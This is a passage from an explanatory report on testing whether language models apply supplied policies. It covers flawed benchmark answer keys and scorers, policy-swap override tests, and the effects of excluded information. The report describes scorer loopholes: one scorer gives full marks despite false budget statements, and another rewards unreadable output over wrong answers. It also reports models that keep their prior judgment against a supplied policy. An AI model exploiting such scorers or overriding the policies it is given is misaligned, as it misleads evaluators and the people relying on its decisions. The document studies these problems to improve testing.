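| Credits | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| Line 22, tax after credits | −1,090 | 0 |
| Other taxes minus payments | 703 | 703 |
| Final amount | −387 | 703 |

A negative final amount is a refund, so the answer key listed a refund of $387. Haiku 5.5's answer that the taxpayer owed $703 was marked wrong, although it follows the form.

With t for tax before credits, c for credits, o for other taxes and p for payments, the released program computes (t − c) + o − p, while the form requires

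max(0, t − c) + o − p.

The two differ only when credits exceed tax. Xiao and Cai changed this one step, reran all 300 cases and found that 27 reference answers changed. Harder problems were affected more often, with three changes at the lowest of three difficulty levels, 11 at the middle and 13 at the highest. RuleArena's code for checking individual calculation steps does apply the zero floor, so comparing the two programs would have exposed the mistake.

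With the corrected answers, the number of accepted responses rose from 209 to 224 for Haiku 5.5, from 241 to 261 for Luna, and from 195 to 220 for Gemma. In 48 of the 61 newly accepted responses, the model had explicitly applied the floor. One Haiku response was no longer accepted. It had matched the original reference answer by coincidence, because it refunded $2,243 of child tax credit, the same amount by which that answer was wrong.

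Reference answers written by people can also break the policy or ignore the question. In one NBA case, the reference answer correctly says that a transaction violates the salary rules but blames Team H, which doesn't appear in the case. The contract came from Team Q, but the scorer rejects a response that names Team Q. In ConditionalQA, one question asks who can accompany Lucy to her grievance meeting other than a colleague or her union representative, but the reference answer lists both.

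Some reference answers are clearly unsupported but hard to replace. In another ConditionalQA case, an employer announces 25 redundancies without a full consultation, and the question is whether it is acceptable to hold no consultation. The reference answer is an unconditional "yes", although the policy says employers should always consult. Xiao and Cai did not change it to "no", because the employer may have consulted in part and the case omits facts that determine which rules apply.

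### A deleted decimal point

LegalBench's scorer for the SARA tax amounts shows how much damage a formatting mistake can do. The scorer deletes commas and decimal points from a response and then reads the first whole number. With p for that number and r for the reference answer, it accepts the response if

|p / (r + 0.1) − 1| < 0.1,

which for most amounts means within about 10%. In one case the reference answer is $259,487. Gemma replied $259,487.13, which the scorer read as 25,948,713 and rejected. It would have accepted $2,594.87, an amount a hundred times too small, because deleting the decimal point turns it into 259,487.

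The formula also fails when no tax is due. If r is 0, p must lie between 0.09 and 0.11, and no whole number does. Four of the 96 test cases have a reference answer of zero, so no whole-number answer to them can be marked correct.

Xiao and Cai fixed the two faults in turn. The table gives the number of accepted responses out of 96.

| Model | Original scorer | Decimal point kept | Zero also accepted |
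|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 8 | 87 | 91 |
| GPT6 Luna | 9 | 83 | 87 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8 | 84 | 88 |

The responses and reference answers did not change. A reader of the original scores would have concluded that these models can barely do tax calculations. Luna also fell from first place to last, though the differences are small.

*On Verifiable Legal Reasoning* (2025) evaluated its system on the same 96 cases, and LegalBench as a whole is still in use. Vals AI's leaderboard, *LegalBench* (2026), ranked Claude Fable 5 first in October with 88.56%. Xiao and Cai do not claim that any published score is wrong, because people who reuse a test's questions often write their own scorer.

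Even after both corrections, this scorer would be too lenient for the hardship grant. A tolerance of about 10% around an income of 1,650 includes 1,810, which is above the limit. A test of the grant should require the exact income and check the decision separately.

### Scorers that check only part of the decision

In one TheAgentCompany task, an agent must tell three managers what their equipment requests cost and whether their budgets are large enough. Xiao and Cai ran invented replies through the official scorer. Replies with the right totals got full marks even when every statement about the budgets was false, because the scorer checked only the figures. Changing one total from $11,917 to $11,918 cut the score from 1.00 to 0.25. A similar scorer for the hardship grant would accept "counted savings are 5,500, so refuse" even if refusing was the wrong decision.

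A scheduling task in WorkArena++ allows at most one hour between requests, but the scorer accepts gaps of up to 24 hours because the program applies the one-hour limit to tasks labelled "tight", and this task is labelled "tight priority". Xiao and Cai constructed the schedules and the replies to managers themselves, so these checks show what the scorers accept, but not how often real agents have benefited from this leniency.

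ConditionalQA's scorer counts a wrong answer as zero but leaves a question out of the average if the response file has no entry for it. A model can therefore score better by producing something unreadable than by answering wrongly. Xiao and Cai required responses in a particular format, and 24 of Luna's and 53 of Gemma's were missing as a result. Counting these as zero lowered Luna's score from 52.34% to 47.93% and Gemma's from 58.02% to 47.23%. Haiku had answered every question and stayed at 58.63%, so Gemma went from less than one point behind Haiku to 11 points behind.

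A missing response is different from a deliberate statement that the document has no answer. ConditionalQA represents that statement with an empty list of answers, which earns full marks on an unanswerable question. The grant office needs the same distinction so that it doesn't count a software failure as a decision to ask for a document.

### Answers that need something the model never saw

LegalBench's other SARA task gives the model an excerpt from the tax code and asks whether a statement follows from it. In one case, Alice is a head of household with a taxable income of $97,407 in 2017, and the statement is that she owes $24,056. The full law sets her tax at $17,544 plus 31% of income above $76,400:

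17,544 + 0.31 × (97,407 − 76,400) = 24,056.17.

The reference answer is therefore right under the full law. But the excerpt stops just before the tax rates, and the worked examples in the prompt don't contain them either, so a model can answer correctly only by recalling the rates or guessing. This makes the case useless for testing whether a model applies the supplied policy, since a model that ignores the excerpt and relies on memory may do best.

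Sometimes a policy omits a convention that the reference answer depends on. RuleArena's baggage rules don't specify which of a passenger's bags should count as the free ones. In one case, counting the second and third items as free gives a total of $1,019, while counting the second and fifth gives $949, because the fifth is heavy and free bags have a higher weight limit. The reference program uses the lower total, so a model that answers $1,019 doesn't match it but may have followed every rule it was given.

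Missing information can also make two cases look identical to the model even though their reference answers differ. In a ShARC example, somebody in Minnesota plans to study nursing and asks whether they qualify for a benefit for Native American students. Two records have the same rule, question, facts and conversation, but the reference answer is "No" in one and the follow-up question "Are you a Native American/American Indian?" in the other. The record with "No" includes a note that the applicant is not Native American, but the model doesn't receive it. From what the model can see, asking looks like the better response, though Xiao and Cai did not choose between the two.

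This may have happened because of how Saeidi and colleagues built the test. They gave annotators questions with their answers and asked them to write a short description of a person who fitted the answers. They then removed those questions and answers from the conversation, so the model could not recover any fact that the description left out.

Conflicts of this kind are rare in ShARC, with one group of identical inputs in the training data, one in the development data and none among 8,276 test records. In PolicyGuardBench, Xiao and Cai found 279 groups of identical inputs with opposite labels, involving 780 records across the training and test data. In one pair, the policy forbids opening account pages when the risk is high, and the log consists of a click on "REPORTS" and an unknown action. One record is labelled a violation and the other isn't. The log may be missing whatever distinguished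 the two cases, or one of the labels may be wrong.

A second version of PolicyGuardBench keeps logs in the training data out of the test data, but its test set still has 60 groups of identical inputs with contradictory labels. A model that always gives the same answer to the same input will disagree with at least 61 of these labels, even if it gives the more common answer in each group. That is only about 0.5% of the 11,545 test records, so the effect on an overall score is small. Test writers can find these contradictions by searching for duplicate inputs, but the search will miss cases that describe the same situation in different words.

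After correcting a reference answer or a scorer, the tester can rescore saved responses. Adding the missing tax rates, or an instruction to minimise baggage costs, changes what the model is shown, so the tester needs new responses and cannot compare the new score directly with the old one.

### Errors that cancel out

A program with errors can still produce the correct final answer. In one DeonticBench case, Alice supports her father Bob. The law gives her an exemption of $2,000 for herself and $2,000 for each dependent, for a total of $4,000. The reference program omits Alice's own exemption but counts Bob twice, because it can derive in two ways that he is her dependent. The total is still $4,000, so the tax is correct. When Xiao and Cai removed only the duplicate, the exemption fell to $2,000 and the tax rose from $25,055.08 to $25,675.08.

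Another program omits the lower limits of some tax brackets. It derives the correct tax of $7,208 for a couple, but also $5,820 and $964 for the same couple in the same year. The test checks only whether $7,208 can be derived, so the program passes.

Xiao and Cai screened 618 of these programs and found discrepancies in 20, although the official scorer accepts the answers from all 618. Part of the reason is that Dou and colleagues had a language model write the programs and kept each one that ran cleanly and matched the known answer. This filter removes programs with one error that changes the answer but keeps those whose errors cancel out.

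The same could happen with the hardship grant. Suppose a program doesn't subtract funeral money and also sets the savings limit at 7,000 instead of 6,000. For the original applicant, it compares 6,400 with 7,000 and correctly grants the application. An applicant with 6,500 in savings and no funeral plan should be refused, but the program grants that application too. To catch the error, the office needs cases that vary savings and funeral money separately. This matters most if the office later wants a program to apply the rules.

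### When a supplied figure is wrong

A reference answer can also end up in the prompt. OpenExempt breaks each bankruptcy problem into steps and can give the model the solutions to earlier steps, so that a tester can see where the model goes wrong. One step calculates the maximum amount of each asset that a particular exemption can protect. For a married couple's $8,200 car, the program gives $4,450 because it applies the exemption only once, although the experts' annotations allow the couple to claim it twice, for up to $8,900. The program for the final step applies it twice and protects the whole car. In 33 of the 100 records that Xiao and Cai examined, the final allocation exceeded the maximum from the earlier step, for a total of 38 combinations of asset and exemption. Rerunning the program for the earlier step doesn't help, because it reproduces the same figures.

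Xiao and Cai used 69 of these records to test whether such figures affect later decisions. They simplified the problem by specifying that both spouses use the federal exemptions, own half of everything and have no debts secured against their property. They asked for the smallest total value that creditors could still reach. Two independent calculations agreed on all 69 reference answers. Each model answered every case once with the released figures, once with revised figures and once with none. The policy, the question and the other facts stayed the same.

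| Model | Released figures | Revised figures | No figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 50 of 69 | 68 of 69 | 69 of 69 |
| GPT6 Luna | 66 of 69 | 68 of 69 | 69 of 69 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 65 of 69 | 64 of 69 | 69 of 69 |

All three models solved every problem when they had only the policy and the facts, so Haiku's 19 failures with the released figures were not due to a lack of ability. In one, a couple had a car worth $54,990. Haiku used the supplied figure of $4,450 for the vehicle exemption and subtracted another $30,850 that the couple could apply to any property:

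54,990 − 4,450 − 30,850 = 19,690.

The model used $8,900 and got the correct answer of $15,240 both with the revised figures and with no figures. The statute in the prompt was the same each time.

Before running the models, Xiao and Cai identified 19 cases in which treating the released figures as limits would change the answer. Sixteen of Haiku's 19 failures were among these cases. In all three of its failures, Luna gave exactly the amount that follows from treating the released figures as limits. Haiku did so in only five of its failures and Gemma in none, so wrong figures can also cause errors in less predictable ways.

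Gemma did slightly worse with the revised figures than with the released ones, and made three new mistakes by not using the general allowance fully. Luna's one new failure was a correct amount in the wrong format. Each model gave only one response per case and condition, so differences of one or two cases could be chance. Haiku's improvement from 50 to 68 is much less likely to be chance, especially since no case went from right to wrong.

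Servantez and colleagues had already found that four of the six reasoning models they tested did worse at calculating the unprotected total when given solutions to earlier steps, which should have made the task easier. They suggest that these models learn in training to solve problems from start to finish, so partial solutions disrupt them. Xiao and Cai's findings raise another possibility, that some of the solutions were wrong. Nobody has tested whether such errors lowered the scores. They could not be the whole explanation, because scores also fell when the models received only a list of the exemptions that applied, without amounts.

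An incorrect worksheet could lead a grant office to turn down an applicant who qualifies. Suppose other software reads the bank statement first and adds the line "Counted savings: 6,400" to the file without subtracting the funeral plan. The policy and the bank statement still support a grant, but a model that uses the added line will refuse it. The model may reason correctly from the wrong figure, so a reader who sees only its explanation could easily miss the error.

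The office could leave such lines out of the file, since the models in this experiment did best without them. If it needs to keep them, it should include some test cases with a deliberately wrong worksheet and derive the reference answers from the policy and the original documents. It should also report those results separately, because a model that fails only these cases can apply the policy but relies too much on the worksheet.

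## Testing whether the decision follows the policy or the model's prior

A model's prior is the decision it tends to give, based on its training, when it has no policy. If the prior agrees with the policy in every test case, the model can get them all right without using the policy. Testing whether the policy determined the decisions therefore requires cases where the policy and the prior disagree.

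### Swapping the policy

The basic test has three steps:

1. Give the model the case record, the question and the permitted outcomes, but no policy, and record its decision.
2. Add a policy that requires a different outcome, and leave everything else as it was.
3. Repeat this for many cases, and count how often the model switches to the outcome the policy requires.

Suppose a model sees the hardship applicant's payslip, register entry and bank statement without any policy, and grants the application. The original policy also leads to a grant, since the applicant's income is 1,650 and the limit is 1,800. If the model grants the application again under that policy, the tester can't tell whether it followed the policy, because a model that ignored it would have done the same. Lowering the limit to 1,600 makes the case useful, because the policy then leads to a refusal.

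A different model might refuse when it has no policy, perhaps because savings of 6,400 look high for someone in hardship. For that model, only the original policy can show whether the decision follows the policy or the model's prior.

| Decision without a policy | Limit at 1,800 (policy requires a grant) | Limit at 1,600 (policy requires a refusal) |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Reveals nothing about reliance | Tests reliance |
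| Refuse | Tests reliance | Reveals nothing about reliance |

The tester therefore has to run the no-policy step for each model and cannot reuse the results from another one.

A model may switch its decision without comparing the two numbers, since a strict-looking policy might make it refuse more often whatever the limit is. To check, the tester can set the limit just below and just above the applicant's income, say at 1,640 and 1,660. A model that compares income with the limit will refuse in one case and grant in the other. Models also sometimes give different answers to the same prompt, so the tester should repeat each prompt to see how often that happens.

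Cases in which the policy and the model's prior agree can greatly inflate its score. If they agree in 80 cases out of 100, a model that ignores the policy and follows its prior scores 80%. Similarly, in a test of Reddit community rules that Mazzoni and Failla used, half of the comments break a rule, so a program that always answers "no rules broken" scores 50%. The best published result they cite for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 is 57.7%, and Jev scored 48.4% when given all the written rules but no earlier decisions.

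### How often two small models resisted

Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, ran this kind of test on content moderation. They used two open models that are small by current standards, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They avoided closed models because the provider may add hidden instructions, and a tester could mistake their effect for that of training.

Each model first decided, without any criteria, whether to remove or allow each of 500 medical claims and 500 social media posts. It then decided again under a permissive policy and a restrictive one. The permissive medical policy removes only claims that contradict established scientific consensus, while the restrictive one removes everything that lacks clear mainstream support. For posts, the permissive policy removes only explicit dehumanization based on characteristics such as race or religion, and the restrictive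 one removes anything offensive, regardless of intent. Barreto and colleagues wrote the policies after seeing the models' first decisions, so that one would be looser than the models' prior and the other stricter.

Let D be the set of cases in which the new policy conflicts with the prior. The *override success rate* is

OSR = (number of cases in D where the model changes its decision) / (number of cases in D),

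and *alignment inertia* is 1 − OSR. For the permissive policy, D contains everything the model had removed at first. For the restrictive policy, it contains everything the model had allowed.

| Content | Model | OSR, permissive policy | OSR, restrictive policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical claims | Llama | 69.4% of 157 | 10.2% of 343 |
| Medical claims | Mistral | 80.0% of 310 | 67.4% of 190 |
| Hate speech | Llama | 50.9% of 373 | 48.0% of 127 |
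| Hate speech | Mistral | 73.4% of 414 | 58.1% of 86 |

Llama's medical decisions stand out because they usually changed to match a policy that allowed more, but hardly ever to match one that required more removals. Testing only the permissive policy would have suggested that the model follows policy fairly well.

These rates are flawed because D includes cases in which the policy and the prior agree. The restrictive medical policy still permits true claims, so a model that leaves one up has followed the policy, but the formula counts this as inertia. The permissive policy still requires removing false claims, so a model that starts allowing them has made a mistake, which the formula counts as a success.

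Barreto and colleagues also give separate rates for true, false, mixed and unproven claims, and for hateful, offensive and ordinary posts. The table below shows the underlying counts for Llama, reconstructed from these rates. It includes only the cases where the label on the claim or post means that the policy requires a change.

| Test | All cases in D | Cases where the policy requires a change |
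|---|---|---|
| Medical, permissive | 109 of 157 (69.4%) | 56 of 70 (80.0%) |
| Medical, restrictive | 35 of 343 (10.2%) | 22 of 130 (16.9%) |
| Hate speech, permissive | 190 of 373 (50.9%) | 156 of 227 (68.7%) |
| Hate speech, restrictive | 61 of 127 (48.0%) | 24 of 28 (85.7%) |

The gap between the two medical policies remains after the correction, so Llama does tend to leave claims up. But the restrictive hate-speech result changes completely, because most of the posts counted as Llama's failures to remove were ordinary ones that the policy allows. The other 53 of the 109 changes under the permissive medical policy involved false claims that Llama should have kept removing.

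Mistral's high rate under the restrictive medical policy is also less impressive when the results are split by class. Mistral removed 63.2% of the true claims it had previously allowed, which suggests that the policy made it stricter overall but did not get it to apply the criterion.

Even the 16.9% can include factual errors as well as resistance. Applying a policy about scientific consensus requires information about what the consensus is, which the prompt doesn't provide. If Llama mistakes a false claim for a true one, it will leave the claim up even if it follows the policy faithfully. The tester could separately ask the model whether each claim has mainstream support, and count only the claims that the policy would remove based on the model's answer. The grant test avoids this problem because its prompt includes the income, the savings and the limit.

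The average probability that models gave to the decisions they kept ranged from 41.1% to 94.7% across models in the results table, although the paper's text gives 60.9% as the lower end.

### Fine-tuning on the new policy

An organisation whose model doesn't follow a written policy might train the model on examples of the decisions it wants. Barreto and colleagues tried this with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adds a small number of trainable weights to a model and leaves the original ones unchanged. They aimed for 1,500 examples per policy. The override success rate rose in two of the eight combinations of model, content and policy, and fell in the other six.

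The largest gain was Llama's under the restrictive medical policy, from 10.2% to 45.2%. Under the permissive medical policy, Llama fell from 69.4% to 33.1%. Barreto and colleagues advise caution about that fall because they had only 527 training examples, most of them labelled for removal. Mistral got worse in all four of its tests, including a drop from 58.1% to 11.6% under the restrictive hate-speech policy.

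The label counts suggest that fine-tuning mostly helped Llama follow the same hate-speech policy, even though its override success rate fell from 48.0% to 21.3%, a drop that Barreto and colleagues call paradoxical. The policy requires removing only 28 of the 127 posts in D, so a model that followed it perfectly would score 22.0%. Before fine-tuning, Llama wrongly removed 37 of the other 99 posts. Afterwards it wrongly removed five, and it still correctly removed 22 of the 28. An organisation that chose the version with the higher override success rate would therefore have chosen the one that followed the policy less accurately.

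They also used TRAK, which estimates how strongly each training example influenced a decision, to see whether the fine-tuning data had failed to influence the decisions where the model kept its old answer. They measured how well this influence separated changed decisions from unchanged ones by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In their table, the AUC is 0.85 or more in six of the eight combinations, although they report seven in the text, and 0.749 and 0.462 in the other two. This supports their explanation in most of the tests, but under the restrictive hate-speech policy, TRAK may partly be separating offensive posts from ordinary ones.

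### Training on policies that contradict each other

A model fine-tuned on a single policy can learn the new labels without using the policy text, because the same kind of post always gets the same label. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) removed this shortcut in *CoPE* by training a model on conflicting definitions of the same harm. One hate-speech policy might prohibit even microaggressions against many groups, while another prohibits only violent threats against a few. The same post then appears in training with opposite labels, so the model needs the policy text to predict the correct one.

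They covered seven areas, including harassment, self-harm and drug sales, and for each wrote a moderate policy and four others ranging from very permissive to very strict. For some areas, they also made three to five further versions of each policy by deleting a detail, such as one protected group, and leaving the rest of the wording unchanged. These versions test whether the model notices small differences, much as changing only the income limit would in the grant office example.

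The method works only if the policies are clear, because a model can fall back on its prior when a policy is vague. To find unclear passages, Chakrabarti and colleagues had a language model reword each policy without changing its meaning, then had a GPT-4-based labelling tool apply both versions to the same posts. Where the labels differed, people reviewed the posts and revised the policy. The process was repeated until the F1 agreement between the two sets of labels exceeded 0.9.

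F1 combines the share of flagged posts that break the policy with the share of violations that the model flags. On posts and policies held back from training, CoPE reached an F1 of 91% for hate speech, compared with 87% for GPT-4o and 73% for Llama-3.1-8B. For harassment, CoPE reached 73%, compared with 30% for GPT-4o and 50% for Llama-3.1-8B. The size of CoPE's advantage is uncertain because GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B are now old, and the same labelling tool supplied many of the reference answers.

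CoPE has 9 billion parameters and was also fine-tuned with LoRA, so neither small size nor LoRA necessarily makes a model ignore policies. The variety of the training policies may matter more. A direct comparison would require running the override test on CoPE, because Chakrabarti and colleagues report F1 rather than the share of decisions that changed with the policy.

### When a policy changes but most answers don't

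Real policy changes usually affect only some cases. For *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 50,000 posts from the Chinese platform RedNotes and had moderators rate them for hostility between men and women on four levels, from safe to high-risk. A policy revision that added detailed exemptions changed the ratings of 10,000 posts. The posts stayed the same, so any change in a rating comes from the policy.

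A model that applied the old policy perfectly and ignored the revision would still rate 80% of the posts correctly, so its overall score would look reasonably good. Only the 10,000 posts whose ratings changed test whether the model follows the new policy, and a tester should report results on them separately.

Lu and colleagues report that after the revision, a fine-tuned model's average precision across the four levels (the share of posts given a rating that deserve it) fell from 77.2% to 65.1%. Its average recall (the share of posts deserving a rating that get it) fell from 76.6% to 65.6%. These results are only slightly better than would be expected if the model had ignored the revision. A model that rated 76.6% of posts correctly under the old policy and kept all those decisions would rate roughly 61% correctly under the new one, plus a few where an old mistake happened to match the new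 rating.

An untrained version of the same model, given the policy in its prompt, fell from about 50% on both measures to about 46%. The smaller drop is not evidence that it followed the revision more closely, because it had fewer correct answers to lose.

Lu and colleagues' own system lost less than two points on either measure. It rates each new post by taking a vote among the ratings moderators gave to similar posts. When the policy changes, people update the ratings of the stored posts, so the system doesn't have to interpret the new policy. This could suit an office that cares only about the outcome, but someone still has to apply the new policy correctly to the stored posts.

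### Rules and facts the model has never seen

Another way to separate the policy from the prior is to invent material the model cannot have a prior about. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023), in *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?*, did this with statutes that use nonsense words. In one, a "rolang" is either a "soultratessly" or a "parkinse", each defined in its own subsection. Alexis is a "portle", which is one kind of "parkinse". GPT-3 wrongly concluded that the subsection on "soultratessly" applied to her.

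GPT-3 answered 78% of questions about the simplest invented statutes correctly, and generally did worse when the statutes had more terms per definition. In 2,204 of its 2,272 errors across 9,000 runs, it said that a provision applied when it didn't. This bias would have gone unnoticed if the right answer to most of the questions had been "yes". With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got all 1,000 of the simplest questions right, although it still struggled with more deeply nested definitions.

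Blair-Stanek and colleagues used invented statutes because GPT-3 had some prior knowledge of the real ones. When they showed it the nine tax sections used in SARA, it correctly identified eight. They also asked it SARA's yes-or-no questions with and without the statute. When the prompt contained no worked examples and didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning, accuracy was 71% with the statute and 38% without. With ten worked examples that included written reasoning, accuracy was 57% either way. GPT-3 is long obsolete, but removing the policy and comparing the scores is still an easy check to run.

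Nonsense words remove the model's prior, so a model that fails on them has trouble applying rules. A model that passes may still fail to follow a policy that contradicts what it learned, so an office needs to test for both problems.

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, compared familiar and invented facts more closely. They took 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous subjects, such as the Apollo program, and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten fictitious versions of each introduction by replacing the names, dates and numbers. They kept these versions coherent, so that parts still added up to totals and events stayed in order. Each question required the same reasoning in every version.

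All nine models tested scored 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points lower on the fictitious versions of reasoning questions whose answers depended on the replaced details. The largest drop for a single type of question was 15.7 points, for the small model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on questions that required inference beyond arithmetic or dates. Across all questions, the accuracy of the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell from 95.67% to 92.30%, so its error rate nearly doubled, from 4.33% to 7.70%.

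The models rarely failed by reciting the real facts. On reasoning questions, only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers matched the answer from the original document. Familiarity seems to help models reason in some other way, which Tighidet and colleagues do not identify.

A grant-or-refuse test could not have shown this, because every cause of error produces the same wrong answer. The grant office could also ask the model for the income limit it applied and the savings it counted. If the model refuses and reports a limit of 1,700, it probably took that figure from somewhere other than the policy.

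Accuracy was lowest on documents that mixed real and invented details. It fell as Tighidet and colleagues replaced up to about half of the real details, and partly recovered when they replaced the rest. A local office may face a similar problem if its grant shares a name with a national benefit but has a different income limit. Extra reasoning didn't close the gap between real and fictitious documents. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with adjustable reasoning effort, the gap was 3.1 points at low effort and about 4.4 at medium and high effort, though the increase could be due to chance.

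### Do newer models behave the same way?

Nobody seems to have published measurements of how often a supplied policy overrides a frontier model's prior. Xiao and Cai's bankruptcy experiment can't be used to measure this, because its policy was real federal law, which probably agreed with what the models had learned.

The closest evidence comes from *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026), which tested models that read a log of an AI agent's actions and decide whether the agent acted safely under a written policy. Four were small, inexpensive models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks but, for example, counted only "clear and significant violations" instead of any violation. This changed between 32% and 71% of the decisions, almost always from unsafe to safe, as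 it should.

They also reworded the policy without changing its meaning, which three people confirmed for each rewording. For a rewording T, they calculated

excess flip rate = P_flip(T) − P_jitter,

where P_flip(T) is the share of decisions that change when the wording does, and P_jitter is the share that change when the model simply gets the same prompt again. The two tests need each other. A model that ignores the policy altogether will pass the rewording test, but it will fail when the policy becomes more lenient.

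Rewording changed up to 9.1% of decisions beyond the jitter. In three of the four models, the most disruptive edit was moving exceptions from the rules they qualify to a separate section at the front. Moving the hardship policy's exception for funeral money to the top of the page should not change any decisions, and the office could check this with a few test cases.

Weng and colleagues repeated the tests with GPT-5.6-sol, a much larger OpenAI model. Rewording caused no more changes than repeating the prompt did, which is a clear improvement. They still classed 31% of its changed decisions as unreasonable, because the cases were clear-cut and the policies had the same meaning. This could be very few decisions, since the 31% is a share of only those that changed.

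Newer models, including fairly small ones, do respond to the policy they receive, and the largest one tested was less affected by how the policy was worded. There is no reason to assume that they, like Llama, would almost never remove medical claims. But the safety tests didn't focus on cases where the policy contradicted the model's prior, and a model can respond well to policy changes on average while failing to follow them on particular subjects. An office that uses a frontier model would have to run the override test on its own cases to find out whether the model follows the policy there.

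### When the wording and the purpose diverge

The policy-swap test assumes that the policy requires one particular outcome, which is doubtful when a rule's wording and purpose support different outcomes. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) studied such cases in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, using everyday rules such as a restaurant's ban on dogs, meant to prevent unruly pets from disturbing customers.

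| | Wording broken | Wording not broken |
|---|---|---|
| **Purpose defeated** | A customer brings a noisy pet dog | A customer brings a squawking parrot |
| **Purpose not defeated** | A disabled customer brings a well-behaved service dog | A customer brings a friend to lunch |

Nunes and colleagues asked models whether a person in a story had broken a rule, and compared some of the answers with those of 115 people. Across five experiments with 13 models, both the rule's wording and its purpose affected the answers. To make sure the models weren't repeating published results, the researchers wrote new versions of the stories after the first four models' training data ended. The models still responded much as people did. Both groups gave slightly less weight to the wording in the new stories, which the researchers had not expected.

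Individual models differed widely in how they weighed a rule's wording against its purpose. When someone broke only the wording, Claude 3 Opus found a violation in 89% to 98% of cases, depending on the instructions, while Gemini Pro 1.5 did so in 54% to 70%. When someone defeated only the purpose, Opus found a violation in about a fifth of cases and Gemini in nearly half. Both are older models. Among newer ones, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the wording less weight when it had more reasoning effort, while GPT-5.5 showed no significant change.

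Nunes and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that models understand what a rule is. An office needs more than agreement with ordinary people's judgments, because it may have good reasons to want a stricter or looser reading than most people would choose.

Suppose a hardship applicant normally earns 1,650 a month, but this month's payslip shows 1,850 because the employer paid 200 in overdue wages. The policy's wording excludes the applicant this month, but a grant would fit its purpose if that is to help people who usually live on little. Conversely, someone with 6,900 in savings might move 900 into an exempt funeral plan the day before applying. That leaves exactly 6,000 in counted savings, so the wording allows a grant, although the exemption was hardly meant for this.

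If the model grants the application with the overdue wages, it may have read the policy carefully and given weight to its purpose, or it may have ignored the policy. The answer is the same either way, so such cases don't belong in a policy-swap test until the office has decided how to read the rule, which determines the reference answer. The office could require the literal reading, permit exceptions that serve the purpose, or have the model refer these cases to a person.

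Writing the choice into the policy doesn't guarantee the model will act on it. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested this with slurs that members of the targeted group have reclaimed as expressions of pride or friendship. Their 300 posts each contained one of three slurs, and at least five members of the relevant community had judged each post. The models classified the slurs as reclaimed or derogatory, first with a short description of the task and then with fuller definitions and explanations of the difference.

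The definitions changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. This is weaker evidence of resistance than an override test would provide, because the models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, are old and many posts would have kept the same correct answer under both prompts. But it is a reason not to treat an explanation that repeats the new definition as proof that the definition affected the decision. If the grant office adds "overdue wages do not count towards this month's income", it can check whether that sentence affects the decision by running the case of the 1,850 payslip with and without it.

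## Testing whether excluded information changes the decision

A tester can run the same hardship case with and without the note of an earlier refusal to check whether the note affects the decision. The right decision is the same in both runs, so any change in the model's decision counts as an error. This differs from a policy-swap test, where the model's decision should change because the right decision does.

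### Running each case twice

The tester runs the original file and records the decision, then adds one line stating that the office refused this applicant before and runs the file again. Both runs should end in a grant. Over many cases, two figures summarise the effect:

outcome change rate = (number of cases where the two decisions differ) / (number of cases)

score shift = average of [P(grant) with the note − P(grant) without it]

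Suppose 12 out of 100 decisions change when the note is added, but three change when the unchanged files are run again. The note then accounts for about nine of the changes. The tester should also record the direction of each change. If five decisions go from grant to refuse and five go the other way, the share of grants stays the same even though ten applicants got a different answer.

Excluded information can change the score without changing the outcome. For example, a note that should not count might lower Jev's confidence in a grant from 0.88 to 0.80. If the threshold for automatic decisions is 0.85, the applicant would then have to wait for a person to read the file.

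The added item has to favour a wrong decision. Adding the earlier refusal to the lower-limit variant would reveal little, because the right decision in that variant is already a refusal.

| File | Added item | Right decision, with or without the item | Mistake to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Note of an earlier refusal | Grant | Refuse |
| Missing proof | Neighbour's letter about how long the applicant has lived in the area | Ask | Grant |
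| Lower limit | Letter describing the applicant's poor health | Refuse | Grant |

A third version of each file contains a harmless line of about the same length, such as the date the office scanned the documents. If that line changes as many decisions as the earlier refusal does, the model is reacting to added text regardless of its content.

### How well human judges ignore evidence

Judges often see evidence before they rule that it is inadmissible, and many courts assume that judges can then ignore it. *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) tested this assumption with 265 sitting US judges. In each experiment, some judges read a case without the inadmissible item and others read the same case with it. A judge who had seen the item could not forget it and decide again, so the experiments had to compare different judges. A tester studying a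 language model can instead run both versions of the case on the same model.

In one case, a teacher lost his right arm after a delivery company's truck hit him. The company admitted fault, and the judges had to set damages for pain and suffering. Some of the judges learned how much the teacher had demanded in failed settlement talks. The judges also read a reminder that such talks are not admissible evidence.

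| Demand the judges knew about | Judges | Mean award | Median award |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | $1,396,000 | $600,000 |
| $175,000 | 53 | $612,000 | $500,000 |
| None | 37 | $808,000 | $700,000 |
| $10 million | 38 | $2,210,000 | $1,000,000 |

The low demand lowered the awards and the high demand raised them. Psychologists call this effect of a number on a later estimate anchoring. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The two groups that saw no demand read almost the same case, yet their mean awards differ by nearly $600,000, because a few very large awards can change a mean greatly.

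The judges also had difficulty ignoring conversations between a client and a lawyer, the sexual history of an alleged rape victim, a plaintiff's criminal record, and information the government had promised not to use at sentencing. But they did ignore a confession obtained in violation of the right to a lawyer. They also ignored what a search had found when deciding whether there had been good enough grounds for it. Success with one kind of inadmissible evidence therefore doesn't guarantee success with another, so an office should test each kind its files contain.

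Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* summarises a meta-analysis of a similar problem in jurors. Inadmissible evidence had a small but robust effect on their verdicts even after a judge told them to disregard it. When the evidence favoured the prosecution, the instruction worked less well if the judge gave no reason for it.

### Earlier scores and labels

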